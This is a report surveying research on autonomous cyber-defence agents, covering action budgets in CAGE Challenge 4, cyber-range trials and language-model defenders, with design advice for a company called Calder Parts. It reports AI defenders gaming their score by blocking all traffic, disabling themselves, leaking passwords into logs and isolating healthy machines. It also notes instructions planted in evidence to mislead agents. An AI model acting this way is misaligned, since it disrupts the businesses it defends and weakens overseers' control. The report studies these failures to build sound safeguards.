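An action budget limits the damage an agent can do, but it can also stop the agent before it has dealt with the attacker. Researchers can measure both effects in a simulator, where an agent can take thousands of servers offline without disrupting a real business. They can also test whether an agent learns to respect a budget or needs an enforcement point to keep it within the limit. Much of the evidence comes from a single simulated training environment.

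### CAGE Challenge 4

In February 2024, TTCP released *CAGE Challenge 4*, a simulated military network, as a public competition. TTCP is a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has seven defended zones, each with 4 to 16 machines. Four agents defend one zone each, and a fifth defends the three headquarters zones. The attacker starts on a contractor's undefended network and always keeps a foothold there, so the defenders can never remove it for good.

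An episode lasts 500 steps. Each agent receives alerts from its own zones, the state of its firewalls, the current phase of the mission and very short messages from some of the other agents. It can't see which machines the attacker controls. Some alerts are false alarms, because each action by a simulated user has a 1 per cent chance of setting one off.

| Action | Steps | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
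| Monitor | 1 | Collects alerts; this happens by default |
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malware on one machine |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that alerts the defenders when the attacker touches it |
| Remove | 3 | Tries to stop malicious processes on one machine |
| Restore | 5 | Returns one machine to a known good state, during which nobody can use it |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens the firewall to another zone |
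| Sleep | 1 | Does nothing |

Most of these actions need a target. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues count more than 80 options for most agents and more than 200 for the headquarters agent. None of the actions isolates a single machine, so experiments in the simulator can't directly test isolation, the central response in Calder's specification. The nearest equivalent is Restore, which also takes a machine out of use.

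The defenders share a score that starts at zero and can only fall. They lose points when users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalty for a failed task in an operational zone is 10 points during that zone's mission and 1 point before it.

### How constrained reinforcement learning works

An organisation could discourage restores by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for each one, but it would have to guess the size. If the penalty is too small, the agent ignores it, and if it is too large, the agent never restores anything. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the budget instead and finds the penalty during training. The goal, in slightly simplified notation, is to

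maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*ₖ] ≤ *B*ₖ for every budget *k*.

*R* is the total reward in an episode, *C*ₖ is the total cost of one type, such as the number of restores, and *B*ₖ is the budget for it. E stands for the expected value, the average over many episodes. Each budget has a penalty weight λₖ, and the agent learns to maximise

*R* − Σ λₖ(*C*ₖ − *B*ₖ).

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes, and the software records the reward and costs.
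2. The software adjusts the agents towards actions that earned more reward after the penalties.
3. It updates each weight by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C̄* − *B*)), where *C̄* is the average cost in the batch and η sets the size of the change.

Suppose the budget is 50 restores, η is 0.01 and the weight starts at zero. If the first batch averages 350 restores, the weight rises to 0.01 × (350 − 50) = 3. A restore that saves users two points of lost work was worthwhile before, but it now incurs a three-point penalty. If the next batch averages 120 restores, the weight rises by 0.7 to 3.7. If the batch after that averages 30, the weight falls to 3.5.

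### The safety-contract experiment

In June 2026, Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested this approach on CAGE Challenge 4. The five agents together had three budgets per episode:

- 50 restores, standing in for downtime
- 10 unfounded responses, meaning restores by an agent that could see no alert
- 20 firewall changes, counting both blocking and allowing traffic

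An episode satisfied the "safety contract" only if the agents kept to all three.

Silva compared agents trained on the score alone with two constrained methods. The simpler method, C-MAPPO-GAT, adds penalty weights to an existing learner, MAPPO-GAT, along with a screen that blocks actions that draw heavily on a budget once it has run out. The other, ACD³-GAT, also shows the agents how much budget remains, gives extra weight to the worst episodes and ranks alternative actions by how far an infection might spread.

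| Defender | Average score | Average restores | Episodes over 50 restores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple alert rules | −8,124 | 115.9 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT, no budgets | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

All eight unconstrained learners that Silva tested broke the downtime budget in every episode. C-MAPPO-GAT broke it in two of 600 episodes, and ACD³-GAT in about 83 of 600. These results cover only the downtime budget, so they don't measure how often the agents kept the whole contract.

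Compliance lowered scores sharply. C-MAPPO-GAT scored about 3,000 points worse than the same learner without budgets, and both constrained methods scored worse than doing nothing for 500 steps, which also stays within all three budgets. In the worst tenth of episodes, C-MAPPO-GAT averaged −9,694 and ACD³-GAT −11,074, against −8,984 for doing nothing.

Silva argues that the trade-off is necessary because an organisation can't deploy an agent that breaks its operating limits, however well it scores. That would be a good reason to accept some loss of security, but here the constrained agents provided no measurable protection. None of C-MAPPO-GAT's episodes were "catastrophic", compared with 3.5 per cent of MAPPO-GAT's. However, Silva defines a catastrophe by the average level of alerts, and the defender that did nothing had no catastrophic episodes either.

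Silva's constrained agents had also trained for only 200 episodes. Extending the runs to 300 barely changed their scores, but that is still very short. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) retrained KEEP, a learned defender from the original competition. It averaged about −2,200 after 500 episodes, but after 10,000, three retrained versions scored between −317 and −190. According to a comment in KEEP's training software, improvement stops at around 50,000 episodes. Silva's agents might therefore become much more useful with longer training.

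Rice and colleagues' measurements also suggest that an agent trained only on the score won't always go over budget. KEEP scored −187 and requested about 77 restores per episode, while H-MARL Expert, another learned defender, scored −136 with 37. Neither had an explicit budget. A well-trained defender can evidently score far better than Silva's agents while averaging fewer restores than Silva's budget of 50, although some of H-MARL's episodes may have exceeded 50 and the comparison doesn't cover Silva's other two budgets.

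Silva also tested whether the agents would still comply when the network or attacker changed. On unfamiliar network layouts, C-MAPPO-GAT kept to the downtime budget in all 120 episodes, while MAPPO-GAT exceeded it every time. Against an attacker that learned from experience, C-MAPPO-GAT's score fell by at most 476 points and MAPPO-GAT's by 1,147. The smaller drop is weak evidence that C-MAPPO-GAT resists such an attacker better, because it gave little protection to begin with. The test also didn't measure whether an attacker could provoke 50 needless restores and then strike when the agents had none left.

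### Restores that never ran

A restore takes five steps, and the simulator discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy, without an error message. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator still deducts a point for every restore requested, including discarded ones, and that this penalty is missing from the challenge's published list. When they switched off the check that stops KEEP from giving orders to busy agents, KEEP sent them about 103 restores per episode. None of these ran, and KEEP's score fell by about 100 points.

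Silva's counts probably include many such requests. Analyse, Deploy decoy, Remove and Restore all apply to the same machines, so restores should make up at most a quarter of the random defender's choices. These four actions take three steps on average, so five agents have time for about 830 of them in an episode, including about 210 restores. The random defender averaged 426 restores, so more than half of them probably never ran.

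Even 210 restores is four times the budget, so the random defender would still have failed. Most of the learners' failures would probably stand too, because their totals were far above 50. But their actual downtime may be well below what the 355 in the table suggests. An organisation counting its own agent's actions also has to separate requests from actions carried out, because a log of requests can make an agent look more disruptive than it was.

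Lost orders also matter when a supervisor steps in. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule that ordered agents to restore machines the attacker controlled. When the rule sent orders immediately, 60.5 per cent ran on KEEP and 35.8 per cent on H-MARL. When it waited for an agent to be free, about 99 per cent ran. Against a more destructive attacker, waiting improved the scores by 173 and 316 points per episode. A supervisor who clicks "restore" needs confirmation that the restore has started.

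### Why an average within the budget still allows overruns

ACD³-GAT averaged 48.2 restores per episode, just inside its budget of 50, but exceeded the budget in 13.8 per cent of episodes. This would happen, for example, if 862 of 1,000 episodes used 47 restores and the other 138 used 56. The update rule depends only on the average, and at 48.2 it lowers the penalty weight by 0.018, which slightly reduces the learner's incentive to limit restores. Silva acknowledges that the method controls the expected cost, not the probability of a violation.

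The screen should have stopped most of the excess, but it blocks restores only after the budget has run out. If the agents have used 49 restores and all five choose Restore at the same step, each request passes and the total reaches 54. Zhou and Zhang's method of reserving part of an allowance before acting would prevent this. Silva doesn't say how many of the 83 overruns happened this way.

Learning to stay within an average is therefore unsuitable for a rule that an agent must never break. With a penalty weight of 3.5, training would still favour a restore that saves ten points, however many restores the agents have already used. Even C-MAPPO-GAT, with two violations in 600 episodes, could have a true violation rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. If each episode were one incident and an organisation had an incident every day, it would expect about one violation a year at C-MAPPO-GAT's observed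 rate and about 50 at ACD³-GAT's. One a year might be tolerable for a cap on laptop restores, but not for a ban on revoking every login in the company.

### Penalties in training and screening before action

A team from two American universities and a national laboratory combined penalties with screening well before Silva. In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) expressed business requirements as logical constraints, such as keeping at least 20 per cent of resources free. They used a solver, a program that works out whether any plan can meet a set of conditions, to check each action the agent proposed. If an action failed the check, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again without carrying it out. Where an action's effects were too uncertain to predict, the system checked the relevant requirements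 afterwards. In a simulation of industrial devices with limited energy for monitoring, the agent defeated its attackers in 99 per cent of cases.

A penalty can teach an agent to save restores for later in an attack, whereas a screen only refuses them. MAPPO-GAT requests about 355 restores in 500 steps, so with a screen added after training, it would use up its budget in about 70 steps and have no restores for the remaining 430. But an organisation can lower a screen's cap within minutes, while changing a learned limit may require retraining. A screen also works in situations the agent never met in training, as long as its count is correct and every command passes through it.

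Silva's results can't show which method did more, because both constrained agents used both. Silva leaves tests of each one alone to future work.

Rice and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, although their experiment concerned busy agents rather than a budget. They trained four pairs of KEEP defenders. In each pair, one defender had a built-in check that prevented orders to busy agents, and the other only lost a point for each useless restore. After 400 rounds of training, the defenders without the check still sent about 152 useless restores per episode. The defenders trained with the check averaged −458, while the others averaged −708, even when the researchers gave them the check for the test.

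This result favours building a firm rule into training as well as enforcing it later, but the evidence is limited. The unchecked defenders were ahead after 100 rounds and fell behind only from 200 onwards. Removing the check also changed how the learner credited actions with later rewards, so Rice and colleagues don't attribute the gap to one cause. The simulator's standard observations also don't show whether an agent is busy, which makes it hard to learn when to hold back.

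Silva also tried a screen that uses the last eight steps and a proposed action to estimate the probability that the agents will exceed each budget within the next 100 steps. The screen replaces the action if the estimated downtime risk is above 5 per cent or the action would immediately break a budget. On recorded episodes, only 0.11 per cent of the cases it accepted led to a downtime violation. When Silva used it to control ACD³-GAT for 100 episodes, 5 per cent went over the downtime budget. This was better than 13.8 per cent but much worse than the result on recorded episodes, perhaps because the screen's decisions led to new situations. The average score of −7,331 was still below the score for doing nothing.

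Firewall changes were a bigger problem. The agents averaged 105 per episode against a budget of 20, but only 31 of the 100 episodes exceeded the limit, so those 31 must have averaged nearly 300 changes each. The way the screen ranks replacement actions may explain this. It first checks whether an action would leave any budget total above its limit. Once one total is already too high, every action fails that test, including doing nothing, and the screen then ranks them mainly by downtime risk. It could therefore select a firewall change even though the firewall budget has run out. An enforcement point should instead refuse any action that adds to an overspent budget.

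For Calder Parts, it would be sensible to train the agent to stay well below each cap and have the enforcement point refuse requests that exceed it. Frequent refusals would suggest that the training target is too high or that the attack needs more action than the cap allows.

### What the simulated costs leave out

Silva counts each restore as one unit of downtime, so restoring a spare laptop uses as much of the budget as restoring a server in the middle of the mission it supports. The simulator already has a measure closer to real downtime, since defenders lose points when users can't work on a machine that is being restored. A budget based on that lost work would distinguish a little-used laptop from a busy server. It would still only approximate real downtime, because a simulation step has no fixed length in minutes and the simulator doesn't model failed backups or technicians who are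 busy elsewhere.

The definition of an unfounded response is also lenient. A restore counts as unfounded only if the agent can see no alert on any machine it monitors, so an alert on one laptop justifies restoring a different, healthy one. Rice and colleagues also applied a stricter test by checking whether the attacker was present on the target just before the restore finished. This was true of only 45.6 per cent of KEEP's restores, which leaves about 42 restores of clean machines in an average episode. Calder's rule requires evidence about the specific machine the agent wants to isolate, so an organisation would need the stricter measure.

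The budgets don't suit an office. Silva calls them stress-test thresholds and expects each organisation to set its own. The seven defended zones contain between 28 and 112 machines, so 50 restores could cover every machine in the smallest network nearly twice. Calder's agent, by contrast, may isolate five of 900 laptops before it has to ask.

Small differences in score are also weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP agent several times on the same 100 scenarios, changing only the random numbers behind its choices, and its average score varied by up to 14.9 points. The gaps in Silva's table are far larger than this, but a company comparing two similar products could easily mistake a chance difference in score for a difference in quality.

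An agent can also score well while making poor decisions. Rigoni and colleagues examined their trained agents' actions at each stage of an attack and found that the agents often chose to analyse a machine that the attacker already fully controlled. They concluded that the learned strategies weren't ready for real networks. *Towards the deployment of realistic autonomous cyber network defence* (Vyas, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the wider field and listed realistic training environments among the remaining research gaps. Tests on real machines can reveal problems that the simulator can't produce, such as a security product that reports a successful restore when the server is still down.

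## Cyber range trials and language-model defenders

A cyber range is a network of physical or virtual machines, separate from any live network, used to rehearse attacks and defences. The machines run ordinary operating systems and security products, so an order to isolate a server goes through real software and may fail. Simulated users send email and open files in the background. Ranges are slow because attacks run in real time, so researchers often train an agent in a simulator and use the range only to test it.

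*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain what can go wrong when an agent moves from simulation to a real network. Part of the problem is that simulated machines, users and attackers behave differently from real ones. The rest comes from how designers define the agent's inputs, actions and score. For example, the inputs may include whether an attacker controls a machine, which no monitoring tool can reliably detect. A cyber range mostly helps with the first part, because its designers still have to choose the actions and the score. Hicks and colleagues also warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to stop attackers by disrupting everyone's traffic.

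### Defenders with full control

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave language-model defenders administrator access with almost no limits, then counted how many "flags", or marker files, an attacking model could capture in an hour. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags when there was no defender. It captured none when a single defender controlled every machine or when each machine had its own defender.

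The defenders did this by setting the firewalls to reject traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so they received full marks even though the same settings would have shut down a business.

Some defenders also disabled themselves. One rejected all traffic to its web server before adding the exceptions it needed, which locked it out. On a more complex range, another turned off password logins on its own machine without first installing a key, and could do nothing for the rest of the exercise. A third changed the company's passwords, but the monitoring system recorded the commands, including the new passwords. That system still had its default login, so the attacker could read the passwords. Calder's specification requires a log of every command, so it should also require the agent to leave passwords out of the log.

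### PocketAgents

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, tried a much tighter arrangement, in which a language model investigates but can't act directly. Each agent consists of three files:

- A manifest names the alerts that start the agent, the actions it may request and the fields its report must contain. It also limits how many searches the agent may run and how many results each search returns.
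- A prompt explains how to investigate.
- A context file describes the network, including trusted subnets and the role of each machine.

The manifest covers part of a permissions specification. It has an action catalogue, but Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet express time-limited blocks, exceptions for particular roles or approval by several people.

Shared software lets the agent search a read-only store of logs. When the agent submits its final report, there are three checks:

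1. The report has the right format and contains every required field.
2. The manifest lists the requested action.
3. Every target in the report appears in the log records that the agent retrieved.

The software enforced the first two during the run. The researchers applied the third afterwards, so it could not have stopped a bad block.

One agent was written to look for command-and-control traffic, in which infected machines contact the attacker's server for orders, and another to look for data theft. Each could request only one action, a network block. The trials ran on a testbed that Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perry*. It runs scripted attackers and defenders on emulated networks, because they found that small implementation details can greatly change how well a defence works. The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware used against the American fuel company Colonial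 Pipeline in 2021.

| Model | Valid block | Failed the format check | Chose no action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All 18 trials | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 trials with a valid block, the attack got no further than the first machine and the attacker stole no files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

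The immediate cause of all four format failures was a final response with no report. In three trials, GPT-4o mini wrote its analysis as ordinary prose. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight report objects along the way but left the report out of its last message. The software ignores earlier reports because the agent may have since revised its conclusions. This is a sensible precaution against a mistaken block, but here it let the attack run to completion. An organisation could have the software request the report once more and call the analyst if the second attempt also fails.

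Barbieri and colleagues had planned 36 trials, but in half of them the model's provider rejected the request before any investigation began, because two of the model names no longer worked and a third model didn't accept one of the settings. Leaving these trials out was reasonable for comparing models, but a company's agent can't respond to an alarm if it can't reach its model. A specification that names a model version should therefore also require a regular test that the version still works.

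No agent requested an unlisted action in the 18 trials, so they did not test whether the action check would refuse one. It probably would, because the check simply compares the requested action with a list. With so few trials, agents could still request unlisted actions in up to about 15 per cent of investigations.

### Checking that the target appears in the evidence

The third check, on targets, guards against a different error. A language model can mistype or invent an address, and a report with an invented address can still have the right format and request a permitted action. Without this check, the software would block a machine the agent had never looked at. All 13 valid blocks targeted the attacker's own server, so the check would not have refused any of them.

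Enforcing it during a run should be fairly easy in principle, since the software already records what each search returns. But the same laptop may appear by its host name in one record and by its network address in another, while a request to disable an account names a person. *ARENA* (2026), a framework for testing whether defence agents work in unfamiliar environments, adds that the same attack produces different records under different logging products. A comparison that requires identical text will reject legitimate requests to block a machine, while one that is too loose may match the wrong machine.

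Even a perfect match shows only that the target appeared in the logs. In one trial, the logs contained harmless monitoring traffic on port 9200 and the attacker's traffic on port 8888, both to the same address. The agent correctly blocked the attacker's traffic, but the check would also have passed if the agent had blocked the monitoring traffic instead, because that was in the logs too.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) used a stricter measure in a simulator, checking whether the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the specific target before acting on it. Four language models did so for only 37.5 to 54.2 per cent of their containment actions. Calder's rule is stricter still, because the policy engine itself counts the signs of ransomware on the machine. The target check is still worth having as a first filter, since it catches invented addresses before the engine does anything else.

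### What the PocketAgents trials left out

Every PocketAgents trial contained an attack, so the trials can't provide a false-positive rate. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next experiment needs a harmless workload. The trials also left out attacks on the agent itself, such as instructions hidden in a log entry. The manifest would limit the damage from such an attack because a misled agent could still only request a block, but that request could target the wrong thing.

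A model that acts too readily could do very well in trials like these. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its PocketAgents trials. In the simulator, however, Barnes found that GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 episodes and at least one wrong action in 82.5 per cent of them. On average, it first acted at about step 4 of 15.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step to act and made a wrong containment in 45 per cent of episodes, but it took no containment action in 37.5 per cent. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against healthy targets.

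The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Barnes gave the agents a wider choice of actions and planted misleading instructions in the evidence. Newer models may also show more restraint. But the contrast means a perfect containment record is weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a quiet day.

### The price of false alarms on a Swedish range

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) took the harm from false alarms into account. They built an office network of 37 virtual machines on Crate, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. In each episode, an automated attacker had two hours and started from a machine that the defenders could not observe or act on, so they could never remove the attacker completely.

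Every 30 seconds, software collected new alerts, and the defending agent could wait or send one of two commands. One powered off a machine, and the other blocked a machine's traffic to other parts of the network. The agent had no command to reverse either one, so a mistake usually put the defender at a disadvantage until the end of the episode.

Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders over 134 episodes:

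- A hand-written policy responded to every alert with the matching command.
- A learned agent called Vejde had trained in a simulator without false alerts.
- A second version of Vejde had trained with 1 per cent false alerts and 1 per cent missed ones.
- A baseline did nothing.

Five people with experience of log analysis also took part. They had a monitoring dashboard and a web form with the same two commands.

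Each machine was rated from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability in the scoring. An office computer was rated 2, 5 and 5. The defender lost 2 + 5 = 7 points for each step in which the attacker controlled it. Whether or not the attack was real, the defender lost 5 points per step for powering the computer off and 2.5 for blocking its traffic. If a block fully protects the machine, it is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that the attacker would otherwise control it is above 2.5/7, or about 36 per cent. For powering off, the threshold is about 71 per cent. For the file server, the defender lost the same number of points by powering it off as by leaving the attacker in control.

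The attacker had two versions. "Guided" went almost directly for the payroll server, while "Exploratory" chose its targets more randomly and reached more machines. The table gives average costs with simulated users present, and lower is better.

| Defender | Guided: attack + defence = total | Exploratory: attack + defence = total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 2,883 + 0 = 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 = 10,875 |
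| Hand-written policy | 1,479 + 8,046 = 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 = 12,157 |
| Vejde | 1,435 + 11,770 = 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 = 14,270 |
| Vejde trained with false alerts | 1,655 + 4,157 = 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 = 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 + 815 = 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 = 2,875 |

(One total differs from its parts by a point because of rounding.)

The automated agents reduced the attacker's damage by roughly half against Guided and by more against Exploratory, but their defence cost was far too high. At 240 steps per episode, Vejde's defence cost against Guided was equivalent to keeping about ten office computers switched off for the full two hours. The human defenders' defence cost was less than that of keeping one switched off.

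Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing worked better than every automated agent. It also did slightly better than the human average, though only three people faced that attacker and one of them did better than doing nothing. Against the Exploratory attacker, the version of Vejde trained with false alerts was the only automated agent that improved on doing nothing, and its costs were still about three times those of the two people who faced that attacker.

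These rankings depend on how much a compromised machine matters compared with an unavailable one. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that attack damage would need to count about 30 per cent more before any agent was worth using against Guided. That estimate roughly fits the episodes without simulated users, but with users present, the averages in the table imply that attack damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much.

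### Why the people did better

Most of the agents' extra cost came from reacting to harmless activity. Adding simulated users raised the three active agents' total costs against Guided by 80 to 109 per cent. In trial runs with users but no attacker, each type of attack sign the software looked for falsely appeared at an average of 3.3 per cent of steps, or about eight times in two hours. The hand-written policy responded to every alert it could.

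The study didn't test why the people coped better, but the set-up suggests some reasons. The people could read the original alerts on the dashboard, whereas the agents received a simplified version. The researchers had mapped most alerts to a sign of attack, whatever their cause, to avoid missing attacks. An administrator's remote login might therefore look to the agent much like an intruder's. People could also look for more evidence before using a command.

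Training was probably another reason, because the original Vejde was trained without false alerts and had no chance to learn to discount them. A version trained with some false alerts waited at 94 per cent of steps, compared with 85 per cent for the original, and its cost against Guided was less than half as high. The false-alert rate in its training was 1 per cent, still well below the 3.3 per cent on the range, so more realistic training might have helped further.

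The human comparison is small, with one recorded score for each of the five people. They also watched a single network for two hours, whereas an analyst on a night shift may have many other alerts to deal with.

None of these agents had an action budget, in training or on the range. Under this scoring, blocking five office computers for a whole episode would add 3,000 points to the defence cost, so limiting the agent to five blocks and forbidding power-offs would have removed about three-quarters of Vejde's defence cost against Guided. The limit would also have let the attacker do more damage if the agent had used up its five blocks on false alarms.

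### When a command doesn't do what its name suggests

Nyberg and colleagues also published a list of mishaps, which is useful for anyone writing an action catalogue. They had planned a third command, for removing a user account, but dropped it because the attacker usually took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine.

Their first version of the traffic block cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the monitoring server, so an agent that isolated a machine could no longer see what was happening on it. They changed the command to leave the monitoring connection open, and Calder's entry for "isolate" should include the same exception.

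Commands sometimes failed because a queue was full, but the software recorded them as successful. Simulated users turned machines back on after a defender had switched them off, until the researchers prevented this. The attacker also malfunctioned for several rounds, which made the defenders look effective. The researchers noticed the malfunction only when they compared the defenders' results with the results of doing nothing.

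### Recording approval separately from execution

A system that records every command as successful can leave an analyst believing that an infected machine is offline when it isn't. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, avoid this by recording a person's decision separately from its technical result. If an administrator approves a block and the firewall rejects it, the system keeps the approval and records the execution as failed. If one field held both, an analyst might mistake "failed" for the administrator's refusal or "approved" for a completed block.

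The system, designed for schools and universities, uses fixed rules to set the risk level and choose the playbook. A high-risk alert can lead to an immediate block if the organisation's policy allows it. A medium-risk alert waits for an administrator, and a low-risk one goes on a watchlist. A small language model on the same computer explains the alert and suggests what to investigate, but it can't approve anything or change the risk level or firewall settings.

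The software checks a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again just before any action, so an administrator can protect an address while a request is waiting. If the software crashes during an action, it looks for the expected firewall rule when it restarts. If it finds the rule, it closes the incident. Otherwise, it holds the incident for a person rather than repeating the command, which might create a duplicate.

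Huynh and colleagues tested these controls with simulated alerts on one computer. All 96 functional tests gave the expected result, including 12 on protected addresses and safety checks, 10 on human approval, and 12 on creating and removing firewall rules. The software also passed two separate crash tests. These results show that the software follows its own rules, but without an attacker or real traffic, they don't show whether those rules would stop an attacker or how often they would block a legitimate user.

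The language model added little. In 30 runs on ten invented cases, the fixed rules and prepared notes produced a valid analysis every time. With the model, only 18 of 30 analyses were valid, even after the software corrected something in all of them, and each run took about 38 seconds longer. The model was very small, and every case fitted a category the rules already covered. A larger model might do better on an unfamiliar attack.

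Delay could be a bigger problem than the average suggests, because the computer handled one model request at a time. Eight medium-risk alerts took 307 seconds, so sixty arriving together would take about 38 minutes at that rate. High-risk blocks don't have to wait, because the model writes its analysis afterwards. For medium-risk alerts, the analysis comes before the administrator's decision, so it would be safer to ask the administrator at once and add the analysis when it is ready.

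### SENTINEL-RL's three tiers

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, also keep the language model away from the main decision. A learned policy examines a map of recent logins around a suspicious machine and chooses what to investigate. A language model then explains the result to an analyst, and a second one, the critic, checks that there is enough evidence. The design sorts actions into three permission tiers:

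| Tier | Actions | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reading data, such as searching logs | Nobody |
| 2 | Reversible containment, such as quarantining an email inbox | The critic |
| 3 | Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as disconnecting a machine | A human analyst |

The paper contradicts itself on the middle tier. In its description of the tiers, reversible containment runs automatically once the critic agent agrees, but elsewhere the paper requires a person to approve any change to the infrastructure. An engineer building from it would have to guess whether the agent may quarantine an inbox at night without waiting for approval. Formal rules would probably have exposed the conflict.

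The tiers also class disconnecting a machine as irreversible, whereas Calder's specification treats isolating a laptop as reversible. Either can be reasonable, depending on the machine and what "disconnect" does.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured detection and speed using recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American research centre. The recordings include a known exercise in which a team of testers played the attacker. On eight days of data that the policy had not seen, 91 per cent of the events it flagged were malicious, and it flagged 87 per cent of all malicious events. The median time from first warning to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.3 seconds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say this includes human approval, but their breakdown has no step in which a person reads or approves anything.

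These results provide almost no evidence about the tiers. The policy could only run four kinds of search or give a final verdict, so it could not choose between reversible and irreversible containment. Recorded data couldn't have tested that choice anyway, because a recorded attacker doesn't respond to what the defender does. If tier 2 acted on every positive verdict, about one containment in eleven would be a mistake at the measured rate, and nobody has measured how much harm those mistakes would do.

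### Whether anyone tested the limits

| System | What it limits | Who approves | Test of the limit | Test of the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketAgents | Actions, report format and searches | Nobody; software checks each report | The format check refused four reports; the action check had nothing to refuse | 18 attacks on an emulated network |
| Swedish range agents | Two commands | Nobody | None | 134 episodes on a range, plus five people |
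| Rule engine with a local model | Protected addresses, duration of blocks, and what the model may decide | An administrator for medium-risk alerts | Functional tests of each control | None against an attacker |
| SENTINEL-RL | Actions by tier | The critic or an analyst, with conflicting rules for tier 2 | None | Detection on recorded logins |

Only one study carefully tested the limits on its agent's actions, and it had no attacker. The two studies with live attacks barely tested such limits, partly because Nyberg and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent trained in a simulator could defend a realistic network. A defender with no limits might also have contained 13 of 18 attacks, so that result doesn't show that the agent stays within its permissions, though a buyer could easily read it that way.

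Testing the limits is the easier job, because it doesn't require an attack or even a language model. Running Calder's rules on all 126 combinations, with extra cases for the budgets, is enough to test the policy engine. The company should also send the forbidden requests on a range and check the machines directly, because the security product could still have acted even if the engine logged a refusal.

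Measuring false alarms takes longer. Calder Parts would need a range that resembles its own network, with simulated users and no attacker. If the agent ran for 30 such days without a needless isolation, the company could be 95 per cent confident that needless isolations would occur on fewer than one day in ten. Running several copies of the range at once would shorten the trial.

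## How organisations set permissions in practice

Commercial products are already used to contain attacks on live networks, so companies don't have to wait for better range trials before letting software do this. An administrator chooses from the maker's settings to determine which machines the product may disconnect and when it needs approval. The makers' descriptions of two such products, Microsoft Defender and Darktrace, give an idea of how much of Calder's specification a company could apply today.

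### Microsoft Defender's automation levels

A Defender administrator sorts devices into groups and gives each group one of the five automation levels listed in Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. The three "semi" levels have names that refer to folders because they govern how Defender cleans up malicious files. A separate function, automatic attack disruption, contains devices and accounts during an attack. Microsoft explains in its set-up instructions that attack disruption can act without approval at the "semi" levels.

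| Automation level | Cleaning up malicious files | Containing a device during an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Automatic | Automatic |
| Semi, core folders | Approval needed in operating system folders | Automatic |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Approval needed outside temporary folders | Automatic |
| Semi, all folders | Approval always needed | Automatic |
| No automated response | None | None |

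Defender does not ask before it cuts off a server, even if an administrator has chosen "require approval for all folders" and might reasonably expect it to. Michael and Roesner found a similar mismatch between expectation and behaviour with Claude's "Needs approval" label.

The levels also have no option to contain a machine automatically after somebody approves the containment, which Calder Parts wants for its eight critical servers. The company would have to choose between containment without approval and "no automated response". The second option also ends automated investigation on those servers, so an analyst would have to investigate each alert and isolate the server by hand.

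Microsoft Defender holds file clean-ups that need approval in a queue. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, it treats a request as rejected if no one approves it within seven days. This default is cautious for deleting files but would be poor for containment, because an attacker can do most of the damage within hours.

During an attack, Defender can block a suspicious device's traffic, isolate the device, disable an account or limit what the account can do on protected machines. Microsoft says staff can undo all of these actions. Isolation also ends automatically after a time limit, whereas Calder's specification keeps a machine isolated until a person has checked it. Microsoft's choice suits a company with nobody on duty at the weekend, since a false alarm on Friday night won't necessarily keep a laptop offline until Monday.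 But if the laptop is infected and nobody has cleaned it by the time limit, the attacker gets the connection back.

Exclusions exempt particular accounts, device groups and network addresses from automatic containment. But an account exclusion doesn't cover responses triggered by a customer's own detection rules, according to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*. A company's own rule could therefore lock an emergency administrator account that the company had exempted.

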